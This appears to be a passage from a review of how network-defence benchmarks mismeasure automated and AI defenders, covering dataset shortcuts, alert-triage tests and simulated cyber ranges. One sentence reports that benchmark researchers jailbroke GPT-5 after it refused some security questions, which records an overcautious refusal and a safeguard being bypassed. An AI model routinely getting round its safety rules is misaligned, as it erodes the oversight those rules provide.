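|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18,000 | 17,440 | 963 | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 97 | 1,173 | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 1,174 | 0.8% |

If 0.1% of alerts are genuine, the agent would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a twelfth of its current rate, for half of its escalations to be genuine. ALERT-BENCH is too small to confirm such a rate because it has only 1,022 benign alerts. Even if an agent closed all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate would be 3/1,022, or 0.29%. At the same recall, its precision could then be as low as 25%.

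The row of the table that applies depends on what the SOC wants escalated. At the supercomputing centre, successful attacks make up 0.01% of alerts. Including failed attempts raises that to at least 27%, which is more than in ALERT-BENCH. Most of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts also come from scans, so the higher figure is in one respect the fairer comparison. But few SOCs would want an analyst to read four million reports of failed attempts, and the centre has a router to block them. If only successful attacks count, an agent that escalates scans will do worse than the bottom row, because it will also escalate failed attempts.

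### Prevalence and ambiguity as separate problems

Bayes' theorem can also be written in odds, which keeps the two problems apart. For an alert with content *x* and prevalence *p*,

odds of an attack = *p* / (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | benign).

The first factor depends only on prevalence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often attacks produce this content than benign activity does. If the ratio is 1, the analyst learns nothing from reading the alert, and the chance of an attack stays at 18% in one setting and 0.1% in the other. If benign activity never produces this content, the analyst can be certain of an attack at any prevalence.

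A test can therefore have a realistic proportion of attacks and no ambiguity. If someone added successful mail logins to ALERT-BENCH until its 225 attack alerts were 0.1% of the total, the lookup on two rule numbers would still catch 220 of them and escalate nothing else. *SIR-Bench* has roughly the opposite problem, since many of its benign cases resemble attacks but 60% of all its cases are attacks.

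Prevalence is the easier of the two to correct for, because anyone who knows an agent's recall and false-positive rate can recalculate its precision at a different prevalence. But that calculation assumes that benign alerts in the SOC are as easy to classify as those in the test. Most benign alerts in ALERT-BENCH are routine logins and connection notices. An agent that escalates 1.17% of these may well escalate a much larger share of the alerts caused by a hired tester or an administrator working late. Its precision at 0.1% prevalence would then be lower than 7.6%.

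## Whether shortcuts solve the published datasets

The lookup on two rule numbers that nearly solves ALERT-BENCH could be a quirk of one simulated network. Older datasets give a better idea of how common such shortcuts are. Researchers have published recordings of simulated networks under attack since 1998, and others have looked for mistakes in them for almost as long. Most of these recordings are meant for testing detectors, not the analysts who triage the alerts, but a detector can also score well by using an artefact, a feature that marks the attacks only because of how someone built the simulation.

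### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. To protect privacy, the laboratory simulated an Air Force base, using programs to generate both the staff's traffic and the attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the traffic as similar to that of a government site with "hundreds of users on thousands of hosts". The 1999 test included more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and false alarms stayed below ten a day.

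McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) reviewed the public record of the evaluations, mainly the first one. False alarms come only from the background traffic, so the false-alarm figures mean little unless that traffic sets off detectors about as often as real traffic does. McHugh found no sign that anyone had checked this, though the laboratory had compared word frequencies in emails and how often staff used various Unix programs. Two decades later, Landauer and colleagues compared simulated and real staff, also without checking how often each set off detectors.

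Real traffic also contains a lot of harmless junk. Badly written network software can set off storms of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that look just like a deliberate flood. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not included any such traffic in the background. The volume of traffic was also very low, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits a second over four days of the data, compared with 500 for a single university building with about 100 workstations.

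The base seems to have consisted of four real machines and a fifth that generated all its background traffic. In the 1998 test, 85 of the attacks McHugh counted were aimed at three machines, and most of the others received only probes and scans. A participant could therefore easily have cut false alarms, without breaking the rules, by ignoring the rest of the base. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

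One of McHugh's objections is that the DARPA evaluators labelled activity by the attacker's intention, which a detector can't see. A few connection attempts may come from an intruder or from a legitimate machine looking for a service. If the evaluators made an attack stealthy by copying a pattern from ordinary traffic, a detector that ignored it lost credit for a decision that may have been reasonable. Some of the attacks may therefore have been ambiguous rather than easy to detect through a shortcut, but the evaluators scored them like the others.

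McHugh's answer to whether any of this had changed the results was "Perhaps and perhaps not". The evaluators had not shown, as they needed to, that the artificial setting made no difference.

### A detector that reads one byte

Every packet starts with a header, whose fields include the sender's address and the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. *PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001) presented a detector that learns the normal range of 33 header fields. The detector found 72 of the 201 attacks in the 1999 data at ten false alarms a day.

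They later discovered that many of these detections came from the TTL, which was one lower in the attack packets than in the background traffic. This was probably because the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even where both used the same network address. Seven unrelated attacks had TTLs of 253 or 126, values that never occurred in the attack-free training data and had nothing to do with what the attacks did.

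To find out how far such artefacts could take a detector, Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built one that "could not possibly work". It examines only packets that open a connection, and only one byte of each. In training on attack-free traffic, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. In the test, it raises an alarm at any value missing from that record, unless another such value occurred in the past minute. They used 43 attacks from an earlier week to pick out promising bytes, then ran the detector on the 177 test attacks that had left traces in the recording. Finally, they mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server and repeated the test:

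| Byte examined | Attacks found / false alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks found / false alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Third byte of sender's address | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Fourth byte of sender's address | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| First byte of window size | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

(The window size is the amount of data that a machine is ready to receive at once.)

A program using only one byte of the address found 45% of the attacks. The four best systems in the official evaluation had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. The comparison is rough because the denominators differ, but a program that contains no description of an attack should not come close to those systems' detection rates.

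The address worked as a shortcut because the simulation had so few outside addresses. Only 29 opened connections to the base in the two attack-free weeks, and half of them had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic. A new address after those weeks probably belonged to an attacker. The university server received connections from 24,924 outside addresses, and new ones kept appearing, as they do at any public website. The real traffic also had 177 different TTL values, compared with 9 in the simulation, and 807 names of browsers and other web programs, compared with 5.

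The overlap between attack and benign traffic was small for two reasons. The attack traffic had TTL values that it should not have had, and the benign traffic varied too little in its addresses, so attacks with unremarkable addresses still stood out. The second fault is harder to notice because it can expose even an attack that faithfully copies a real one. The simulated email traffic had the same fault. Its only connections that skipped the usual opening greeting were two kinds of attack, but 3% of real mail connections skipped it too.

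Mahoney and Chan also ran more serious detectors on the mixed traffic. Detections by LERAD, one of their own, fell from 87 to 30. They then judged whether each detection had a sensible explanation. For example, an unfamiliar address is a good reason to suspect a remote login but not a visit to a public website. The share that did rose from 56% to 83%, though they admit the criteria are somewhat subjective.

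The real traffic came from one server and was about three years newer than the simulation, so some of its variety may come from newer software. It also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests that nobody had planted. Neither complication explains a fall from 79 detections to none. The one-byte detector also gave similar results with two other selections of real traffic.

### KDD Cup 99 and the distance to real networks

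The 1998 DARPA network recordings became the material for KDD Cup 99, a machine-learning contest with 25 participants, and researchers went on testing new methods on the contest data. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that the contest data's shortcomings led to an improved version, NSL-KDD, in 2009. But editing the records cannot add variety that the original simulated traffic lacked. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) described the 1999 DARPA data as still widely used, although researchers knew about its artefacts.

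Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why detectors based on machine learning did well in papers but were rare in working networks. They gave several reasons besides poor test data. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, whereas these detectors are supposed to find attacks unlike any seen before. Mistakes also do more harm than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does little damage, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Ordinary traffic varies so much, even within one network, that unusual activity is often harmless. When a detector reports something abnormal, the analyst still has to work out whether it matters.

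If they are right, a detector can fail in a real network even when its test data contained no artefacts. A drop in performance outside the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts, and researchers have to look for them directly.

### What is wrong with CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 by recording a network of 14 machines under attack. The dataset summarises each connection, or flow, in about 80 statistics such as its duration and number of bytes. Researchers mostly work with these summaries because the raw recordings are huge and slow to search.

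Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, went back to the raw recordings of this dataset and six others. (NIDS stands for network intrusion detection system.) Programmers call a sign of possible trouble in code a "bad smell", and Flood and colleagues found six such signs in the data:

| Smell | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor diversity | The attacker repeats nearly the same action | All denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 request one web page |
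| Highly dependent feature | A detail unrelated to the attack gives it away | TTL in UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015 |
| Unclear ground truth | Background services carry an attack label for no stated reason | Most of the "Generic" attacks in UNSW-NB15 are look-ups of internet names |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails and leaves almost identical traces | Password guessing against a closed port in CIC-IDS2018 |
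| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look varied | CICIDS2017 resends over 15% of packets, against a normal maximum of about 3% |
| Wrong label | The label does not describe the activity | Many "SQL injection" flows in CICIDS2017 are harmless page requests |

A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with requests. The attacker in CICIDS2017 always requested the web server's default page, so in 97% of these flows the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No benign flow had a reply of that size, because ordinary users never opened the default page. A detector could therefore recognise the attack by the size of that page.

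Earlier studies by Engelen, Liu and others found errors in the labels and in the program that calculates the flow statistics, and corrected versions of the data now exist. But correcting the errors can make the task easier by revealing how uniform an attack is. In the original data, the total length of the packets sent is exactly 7,920 bytes for 72.7% of the flows labelled Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory. After correction, the figure is 100%.

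LUCID, a neural network for detecting denial-of-service attacks, uses ten features from each of a connection's first packets. With ten packets, or 100 numbers per connection, it reached an F1 of 0.997 on CICIDS2017. Flood and colleagues gave a random forest (a vote among many simple decision trees) three numbers per connection, and it also scored 0.997. Most of its remaining errors were connections that had failed to open. Without those connections, its score was perfect. Readers would have been suspicious of a perfect score from three numbers, but a score of 0.997 suggests that a hard problem is nearly solved.

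### How researchers find shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One way to find them is to examine what a trained model relies on. A neural network's internal calculations are hard to read, so *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a program that uses a trained model and its training data to build a decision tree that imitates the model's answers. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the TTL above 63?", and a person can read the first few to see what matters most. The tree explains the model only if their answers closely agree. Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee on published models to look for shortcuts, false correlations and failures on data unlike the training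 data.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a search of this kind at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The researchers trained four different models on campus traffic and extracted a tree from each. The tops of the trees were identical, and all four models relied on the TTL. The researchers found that nearly all the machines that generated benign traffic had the same TTL, because the campus network has a flat structure with few layers between machines. They changed how they collected data and retrained the models, but then all the trees depended on the window size in the first reply. They removed that shortcut too, and the third set of trees showed no obvious shortcut.

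The first repair had only led the models to a different shortcut, so one clean-up is not enough. The tree also couldn't show by itself that the TTL was an artefact, because that required knowing how the campus network was laid out. A tree shows only what a particular model used, and another model might use something else in the same data.

Flood and colleagues test the data directly. For each class of attack, they train a random forest on one feature at a time to separate that class from benign traffic, and keep the best result:

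dependence on one feature = max over features *i* of F1(feature *i* alone).

They published scores for 65 classes of attack in the seven datasets. The table counts those where a single feature reached an F1 of at least 0.95:

| Dataset | Classes with a score | One feature reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| ISCX 2012 | 5 | 1 |
| CTU-13 | 12 | 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 2 |
| CICIDS2017 | 12 | 9 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 14 | 10 |
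| ToN-IoT | 9 | 7 |
| Bot-IoT | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 38 |

In well over half of the classes, one feature nearly solves the problem. Such a feature can reflect a real property of the attack. A flood of requests differs from normal use in its volume, for example, and a good detector should use the difference. But Flood and colleagues say that they saw few connections between the decisive features and what the attacks do, and one comparison supports them well. In CIC-IDS2018, the sender's initial window size almost perfectly identifies Hulk, a denial-of-service tool. CICIDS2017 also contains a Hulk attack, but there a random forest using the same feature didn't classify a single Hulk flow correctly. If the window size were part of how Hulk works, it should have helped in both datasets.

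They also ran their measures on a collection of mostly real datasets from other fields, such as medical tests and satellite images, and found problems a third as often. None of those datasets contains real network traffic, so the comparison can't show how easily a single feature would separate out attacks in such traffic.

UNSW-NB15 has a modest count in the table, but its TTL values have the same fault as DARPA's. TTL values differ between operating systems, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of them from the machines that received benign traffic. TTL and network protocol together separate attacks from benign flows with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues changed the protocol and related timing and set the TTLs of the attack flows to benign values. Every model they tested then missed every attack.

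Hardly anyone had looked for these problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used the seven datasets. They judged that in 28 of the papers the researchers had assumed no irrelevant feature revealed the attacks. Only a few researchers seemed to have opened the raw recordings.

### Effects on comparisons between defenders

The argument that simulated tests can support limited claims depends on shortcuts helping the compared defenders about equally. It can fail in cases like LUCID and the three-number baseline, which both score 0.997. The test can't show whether LUCID's extra components are useful, though they might be in a more varied network.

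A second case is a method for recognising a new kind of attack from only 100 examples, which its designers tested on UNSW-NB15. Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment and got an accuracy of 88.0% for the method and 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. They then removed flows that appeared in several attack classes, along with suspiciously helpful features such as the TTL. The method fell to 83.5% while the ordinary network stayed at 82.0%, so most of the method's advantage had come from flaws in the data. An ordinary network trained for longer scored 84.8% on the original data and 84.4% on the cleaned data, which moved it from below the method to above it. That final gap is less than one point and may be luck, but flaws that help one method more than another can reverse a ranking.

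Removing a suspected shortcut can also mislead if the labels are wrong. CADE is a program that flags kinds of traffic missing from its training data. On the infiltration attack in CIC-IDS2018, its F1 was 0.9999 with the time of each flow and 0.054 without it. The time could have served as a shortcut because the attacks took place in short periods. But with corrected data, CADE scored 0.996 on the same attack without the time, so the faulty data had lowered the score more than the loss of the shortcut. Flood and colleagues describe the results as severely degraded in every set-up but the original, although their figures show this collapse after correction only for password guessing, where F1 fell to zero.

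### Old recordings in a new test

SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tests language models on alerts made from two public recordings of network traffic, CICIDS2017 and TII-SSRC-23. TII-SSRC-23, from 2023, has separate files for benign and malicious traffic. The researchers cut the recordings into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two detection tools, Snort and Suricata, on them with standard rules. For each alert in the test, the model gets the alert's text and the matching piece of traffic, and it can run analysis programs on the traffic before deciding whether the alert is a true or false positive.

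The answer key comes from the datasets' own labels. An alert that matches only malicious flows counts as a true positive, and one that matches benign flows, or comes from a piece with only benign traffic, counts as a false positive. Four models took the test. The table gives the number of correct decisions and adds a do-nothing baseline that closes every alert:

| Defender | TII-SSRC-23: attack (of 50) | TII-SSRC-23: benign (of 50) | CICIDS2017: attack (of 5) | CICIDS2017: benign (of 30) |
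|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |
| Close everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

GPT-5's accuracy is 98% on the first set and 97.1% on the second. The second figure is less impressive because closing every alert in that set unread would be correct for 30 out of 35, or 85.7%. DeepSeek-Reasoner has the same accuracy on that set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes only one more correct decision.

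The samples are also small. If the alerts were independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy would run from 93% to 99.8% on the first set and from 85% to 99.9% on the second. Its recall on CICIDS2017 was four out of five, and the interval for that would run from 28% to 99%. The actual uncertainty is larger because many alerts come from the same few recordings and may be near copies of each other.

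GPT-5 did not escalate any of the 80 benign alerts, but the test is too small to rule out a false-positive rate that would matter in practice. By the same rule of thumb as before, the rate could be as high as 3/80, or 3.8%, even if the alerts in a real SOC were no harder. Where 0.1% of alerts come from attacks, that rate would give a precision of about 2.5%.

The scores support the claim that GPT-5 beats GPT-4o-mini on these alerts, because a gap of 23 alerts in 100 is too large to be luck. They don't establish that GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made only two more mistakes on the first set and three more on the second. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, because GPT-5 had treated some of the benchmark's questions as violations. A company using GPT-5 without a jailbreak might get different results.

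Errors in the old labels could affect the new scores too. Only five attack alerts come from CICIDS2017, so one wrong label changes recall by 20 percentage points. Each of the four models missed one of the five. If they all missed the same alert, its label would be worth checking, since the dataset contains harmless requests labelled as attacks. The published totals don't show which alert each model missed.

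### Artefacts and untrained language models

Like the agents in ALERT-BENCH, the language models in SIABench got no labelled examples or feedback, so they had no basis for linking a reply of 11,595 bytes to an attack. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, but a system still needs examples or feedback to learn an arbitrary shortcut. The single-feature scores therefore can't be assumed to apply to GPT-5.

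A language model may have learned about the dataset before the test. CICIDS2017 has been public for years, and its documentation gives the times of the attacks. The example alert in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* still contains the date, the time to the microsecond and the machines' addresses, so a model that remembered the attack times could infer the answer. For a different part of the benchmark, which asks about known incidents, the researchers reworded the scenarios, renamed files and tried some models on newer tasks, but those tasks did not include triage. The test therefore doesn't rule out that a model recalled the attack times, though none of this shows that any model did.

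Some shortcuts also work without any memory of the data, because they match general knowledge of security. In TII-SSRC-23, the benign files contain traffic such as audio, video and text, while the malicious files contain floods, password guessing, scans and a Mirai infection. Each piece of traffic comes from only one kind of file, so a model that finds thousands of login attempts in a piece can escalate the alert without checking whether the connection had an innocent cause. In a working SOC, the same piece would usually also contain a lot of ordinary activity, and the login attempts might come from a broken backup program.

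An agent with access to a longer recording could also find artefacts by comparison. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector simply recorded the normal values and reported new ones, without learning what an attack looked like. A language model that can count events and search for rare values, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH could, can do much the same during an investigation. Developers can also give the model a shortcut in its instructions, as may have happened with AIDA.

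These shortcuts don't guarantee a good score, since GPT-4o-mini escalated 16 of the 30 benign alerts from CICIDS2017. The stronger models' results could reflect good judgement, easy alerts or both. To separate the two, researchers could change the dates, addresses and TTLs in the alerts, mix the attacks into ordinary traffic, and retest the same models. If GPT-5 still scored 98%, the removed artefacts would no longer plausibly explain its score.

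## What happens to scores when ordinary users are added

Mixing old attacks into ordinary traffic would show how much GPT-5's score depended on having no background traffic. The equivalent on a live test network is to run the same defenders against the same attacker with and without users. If a defender recognises attacks only because nothing else is happening, its score should collapse when users are added. If users make the job harder for all defenders to a similar degree, scores should fall but the ranking should stay much the same, as supporters of simulated tests would expect.

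Nyberg and colleagues tested how adding ordinary users affects scores on their cyber range. The CAGE challenges also have simulated users, but it is harder to tell how those users affect scores.

### Simulated users in the CAGE challenges

The first two challenges are set in a small company network and the third in a network of drones, as *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes. The official evaluation of the second challenge left out the simulated user that raises false alarms. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, reran that evaluation with two of the best entries. In the third of the games where the attacker did nothing, both defenders scored zero, the best possible score, and took no action on nearly every turn. With false alarms, they would probably have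 restored a machine occasionally and lost points for it.

The second challenge also let defenders act without evidence. Defenders lost points for restoring a machine, but trying to remove an intruder carried no penalty, even when there was none. The winning entry spent about 56% of its turns on removals, but only 0.26% of its turns were removals from a machine where the attacker had a kind of access that removal can end. Claypoole and colleagues argue that the penalty for such actions should depend on how many users they affect.

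Wolk and colleagues trained a defender under ideal conditions, with no false alarms, no missed attacks and advance knowledge of which attacker it faced. It scored −54.7, only 2.4 points better than their best competition entry. If the evaluation had no users, there were few false alarms to remove, so this small difference can't show that users have little effect on scores. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that the simulator was also faulty. It sometimes failed to show the defender an attack, and only certain kinds of attack reliably lowered the defender's score.

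According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), users in the fourth challenge raise false alarms, and the defender loses points when they can't work. They also occasionally fall for a phishing message that lets the attacker into a random machine. Removing users would therefore change the noise, the scoring and the attack at once.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, ran more than 100 sets of 100 games with different attackers and defenders, but always with the users present. Their records can't show what the users cost a defender, but they do show how little an alert reveals. In one set of games, they counted a machine as flagged if an alert had named it since its last clean-up. The attacker was present on 28.5% of flagged machines, compared with about 20.8% of all machines. From their figures, about 52% of compromised machines were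 flagged at any time, and so were about 34% of clean ones. The overlap between the two groups is

min(0.52, 0.34) + min(0.48, 0.66) = 0.82.

The overlap by rule number in ALERT-BENCH was about 2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one describes machines over time and the other describes single alerts. Users also cause only some of the flags on clean machines, since the attacker's scans can flag machines it never enters. Still, the alerts in CAGE Challenge 4 clearly don't give the answer away.

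The benchmark's weakness is that it penalises wrong decisions so lightly. Rice and colleagues studied KEEP, which came fifth of 14 in the competition and is one of two leading defenders with public code. KEEP restored 77 machines per game, and the attacker was on only 45.6% of them. The simulator deducts one point for each restoration, although the reward tables in the challenge's instructions don't mention this. KEEP therefore lost about 42 points per game to needless restorations, plus whatever was lost while users' machines were down. Its average score was −187, compared with −6,593 for a defender that did nothing, so it avoided 97% of the loss even though more than half of its restorations were needless.

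Better information didn't raise the score either. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that had accurate information about which machines the attacker controlled. It restored those machines, and when there were none, KEEP made the decisions. The share of correct restorations rose from 45.6% to 65.2%, but the score was 5.5 points lower than KEEP's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule gained 31 points by repairing more damage but lost 37 more points on restorations. A cleverer use of the same information might have helped, but in this game a defender can get better at recognising intruders without scoring higher.

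The restoration charge also accounts for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and the other public defender, H-MARL Expert. Small gaps between defenders may be due to chance. Scores for the same version of KEEP differed by up to 15 points between sets of 100 games, and first and second place in the competition were less than five points apart.

### The same range with and without users

Nyberg and colleagues changed the noise from simulated users without changing the scoring. A defender on their range receives the same penalty for switching off a machine whether or not a simulated user is on it, so the users add alerts but no new penalties. This makes their experiment easier to interpret than a version of CAGE Challenge 4 without users would be.

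They ran 134 two-hour episodes, about 30 for each of four policies:

- "Do nothing" takes no action.
- "Heuristic" responds to every attack step it sees by switching off the machine concerned or blocking its traffic.
- "Vejde" learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, over two million moves.
- "Vejde with noise" had the same training, except that the simulator showed it a false alert 1% of the time for each attack step and hid a real one equally often.

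Before each episode, the researchers randomly chose whether to include the users, which of two strategies the automated attack tool, Lore, would use, and whether to remove up to three minor machines. Removing machines made no significant difference. Under the "Guided" strategy, Lore targeted only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. Under the "Exploratory" strategy, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available.

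Without users, the measured false-alert rate was 1.7% per time step, so a given attack step would falsely appear about four times in an episode of 240 time steps. With users, the rate was 3.3%, which would make it about eight times. Both rates are higher than the 1% used to train "Vejde with noise", and "Vejde" was trained with no false alerts.

The return is the total cost of the episode with a minus sign, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation:

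| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2,904 ± 133 | −2,883 ± 117 | −11,020 ± 826 | −10,875 ± 546 |
| Vejde with noise | −3,214 ± 429 | −5,812 ± 694 | −7,779 ± 5,723 | −8,597 ± 4,745 |
| Heuristic | −4,721 ± 514 | −9,525 ± 929 | −11,586 ± 1,737 | −12,157 ± 1,467 |
| Vejde | −6,307 ± 1,332 | −13,205 ± 1,569 | −12,422 ± 955 | −14,270 ± 1,181 |
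| People | not tested | −2,956 ± 564 | not tested | −2,875 ± 365 |

Against the Guided attacker, adding users lowered the returns of the three active policies by 80% to 109%. Most of the extra penalty came from the defenders' countermeasures. For "Vejde with noise", the penalty from countermeasures rose from 1,541 to 4,157, while the penalty from the attack hardly changed (1,673 without users and 1,655 with them). For the other two, the attack penalty also rose, perhaps because the attacker had more time while these policies dealt with false alerts.

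A defender that mistakenly switches off a machine with an availability rating of 4 in the first minute loses up to 4 × 240 = 960 points, because it has no command for turning the machine back on. That is a third of all the damage the Guided attacker does when nobody stops it.

Users made much less difference against the Exploratory attacker. Returns fell by 5% to 14%, and for "Heuristic" and "Vejde with noise" the effect wasn't statistically significant. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this attacker was already scanning the office machines and trying to connect to them, even when it couldn't take them over. The scans raised alerts on the same machines as the users' work did, so the policies were reacting to alerts there before users were added.

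With users present, "Vejde with noise", which was trained with false alerts, had less than half the cost of "Vejde" against the Guided attacker and about 60% of it against the Exploratory one. A simulation without false alarms may therefore not only inflate a defender's score but also train it to treat every alert as an attack. According to the study's abstract, the reinforcement-learning agents in general defended more efficiently than the heuristic. This is true only of "Vejde with noise", since "Vejde" did worse than "Heuristic" in all four conditions.

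### Why the order stayed the same

For each attacker, the four policies ranked in the same order with and without users. This supports the view that a test can rank defenders correctly even if its scores are too high. A buyer who saw only the results without users would have chosen the same policy but expected far lower costs.

The support is weaker than it looks, because the policies differed so much in how often they acted. "Vejde with noise" waited on 94% of its turns, "Heuristic" on 88% and "Vejde" on 85%. Against the Guided attacker, the policies ranked in order of how often they waited, with "do nothing" first. Extra false alerts make a defender that already acts often act more, so they tend to widen the gaps between scores without changing the order. A harder test of the ranking would compare policies that act equally often but on different alerts.

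Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Each policy was run for thirty episodes across four conditions, so each mean is based on roughly eight episodes. The results for "Vejde with noise" against the Exploratory attacker varied widely, partly because the policy let the attacker into the office network in some episodes. With users present, its lead over doing nothing is 2,278 points, but the standard error is 4,745/√8 ≈ 1,700. The ranking against the Guided attacker with users present is much less likely to be due to chance, since the gaps there are several times the standard deviations.

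### When doing nothing wins

No automated defender beat "do nothing" against the Guided attacker, with or without users. The attacker took over few valuable machines, and the cost function penalised countermeasures heavily, so a defender had to be very precise for its actions to improve its score. Every active policy reduced the damage from the attack, but the penalties for its countermeasures outweighed that reduction, so the low scores don't show that the agents failed to stop the attack.

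The costs in the study make it possible to calculate how much worse the attack would have to be to justify each defender. If attack damage counted *k* times as much, a defender would match "do nothing" when

*k* = defence cost / (attack cost under "do nothing" − attack cost under the defender).

Against the Guided attacker, this gives:

| Defender | Attack cost with users | Defence cost with users | *k*, no users | *k*, users |
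|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vejde with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Heuristic | 1,479 | 8,046 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Vejde | 1,435 | 11,770 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | not tested | 1.1 |

Nyberg and colleagues say that attack damage would have to be roughly 30% higher for any of the agents to be worthwhile. That figure fits "Vejde with noise" when there are no users, but with users present the damage would have to be more than three times as high. Against the Exploratory attacker, the same agent would still break even if attack damage counted about 30% less. Whether a defender is worth having therefore depends on the users, the attacker and how heavily interruptions are penalised, all of which the test's designers choose.

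In some early rounds, Lore wasn't working properly, and the researchers attributed its poor results to good defending. They noticed the problem only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they started each day with a round in which Lore attacked an undefended network, to confirm that it still worked.

At first, the simulated users could turn machines on, as real staff can, so they kept restarting machines that the defender had switched off. The researchers removed this ability, which made the defenders' actions easier to measure but made the simulated users less realistic.

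### People on the range

All five people defended the network with users present, three against the Guided attacker and two against the Exploratory one, and did far better than the agents. Against the Exploratory attacker, their average cost was 2,875, a third of the best agent's and about a quarter of the cost of doing nothing. They were also much better at ignoring false alerts, and spent about 1,000 points on countermeasures, while the best agent spent more than 5,500.

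Against the Guided attacker, however, the three people scored about the same as "do nothing". They lost 815 points to countermeasure penalties and prevented 742 points of damage, which put them 73 points behind. That gap isn't meaningful with only three people and a standard deviation of 564. They were clearly more selective than the agents, whose countermeasure penalties were five to 14 times as large. But the total score alone doesn't distinguish people who found and partly contained an intruder from a defender that never looked for one.

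The comparison between people and agents isn't a fair test of judgement, because they had such different information. The people could read the full alerts, but the agents saw only the attack steps that the translation program produced from them. Nyberg and colleagues had designed this translation to miss as little as possible, so it turned most of the alerts they had observed into attack steps, whatever had caused them. A person could open an alert and see that an ordinary program had set it off, but an agent saw the same alert only as a sign of an attack. A technical fault also prevented one attack step, meant to show connections to other parts of the network, from ever appearing.

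The agents had also trained on a slightly different task. In the simulator, a defender could shut the attacker out completely. On the range, the machine where Lore started was supposed to send alerts like the others, but by mistake it had no monitoring software, so the defenders could neither see nor control it. Lore could keep scanning from there even after they had blocked it everywhere else.

People may therefore have outperformed the agents because they had better judgement, better information or both. To find out which, researchers could give people the translated attack steps or give an agent the full alerts. If people did just as badly as the agents with the reduced information, the translation would explain the gap. Even then, five people are too few for a precise estimate of human performance.

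### A different attacker can change the order

Adding users to the range didn't change the ranking, but changing the attacker did. "Vejde with noise" came second to "do nothing" against the Guided attacker and first against the Exploratory one.

A clearer example comes from McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security. They trained defenders on a copy of the second CAGE challenge, which has one attacker that heads straight for the most important server (B-line) and another that works its way through the whole network (Meander). The table gives the average scores:

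| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |

The ranking of the three defenders reverses. McFadden and colleagues recommend training against both attackers, but the advantage in their results is small. When the test also mixed the two attackers, the defender trained on both scored −60.2 and the one trained on B-line alone scored −61.4, a difference well within the uncertainty. Scores also depended on who moved first. A defender that had learned to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when it did so in the test and −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

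Knowing which machines are compromised can also improve the score much more when the attacker is stronger. Rice and colleagues gave the attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 new priorities, so that it took full control of machines faster and kept returning to those it already held. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116. A version of the rule with access to this information improved the score by 625 points, compared with about 12 against the standard attacker.

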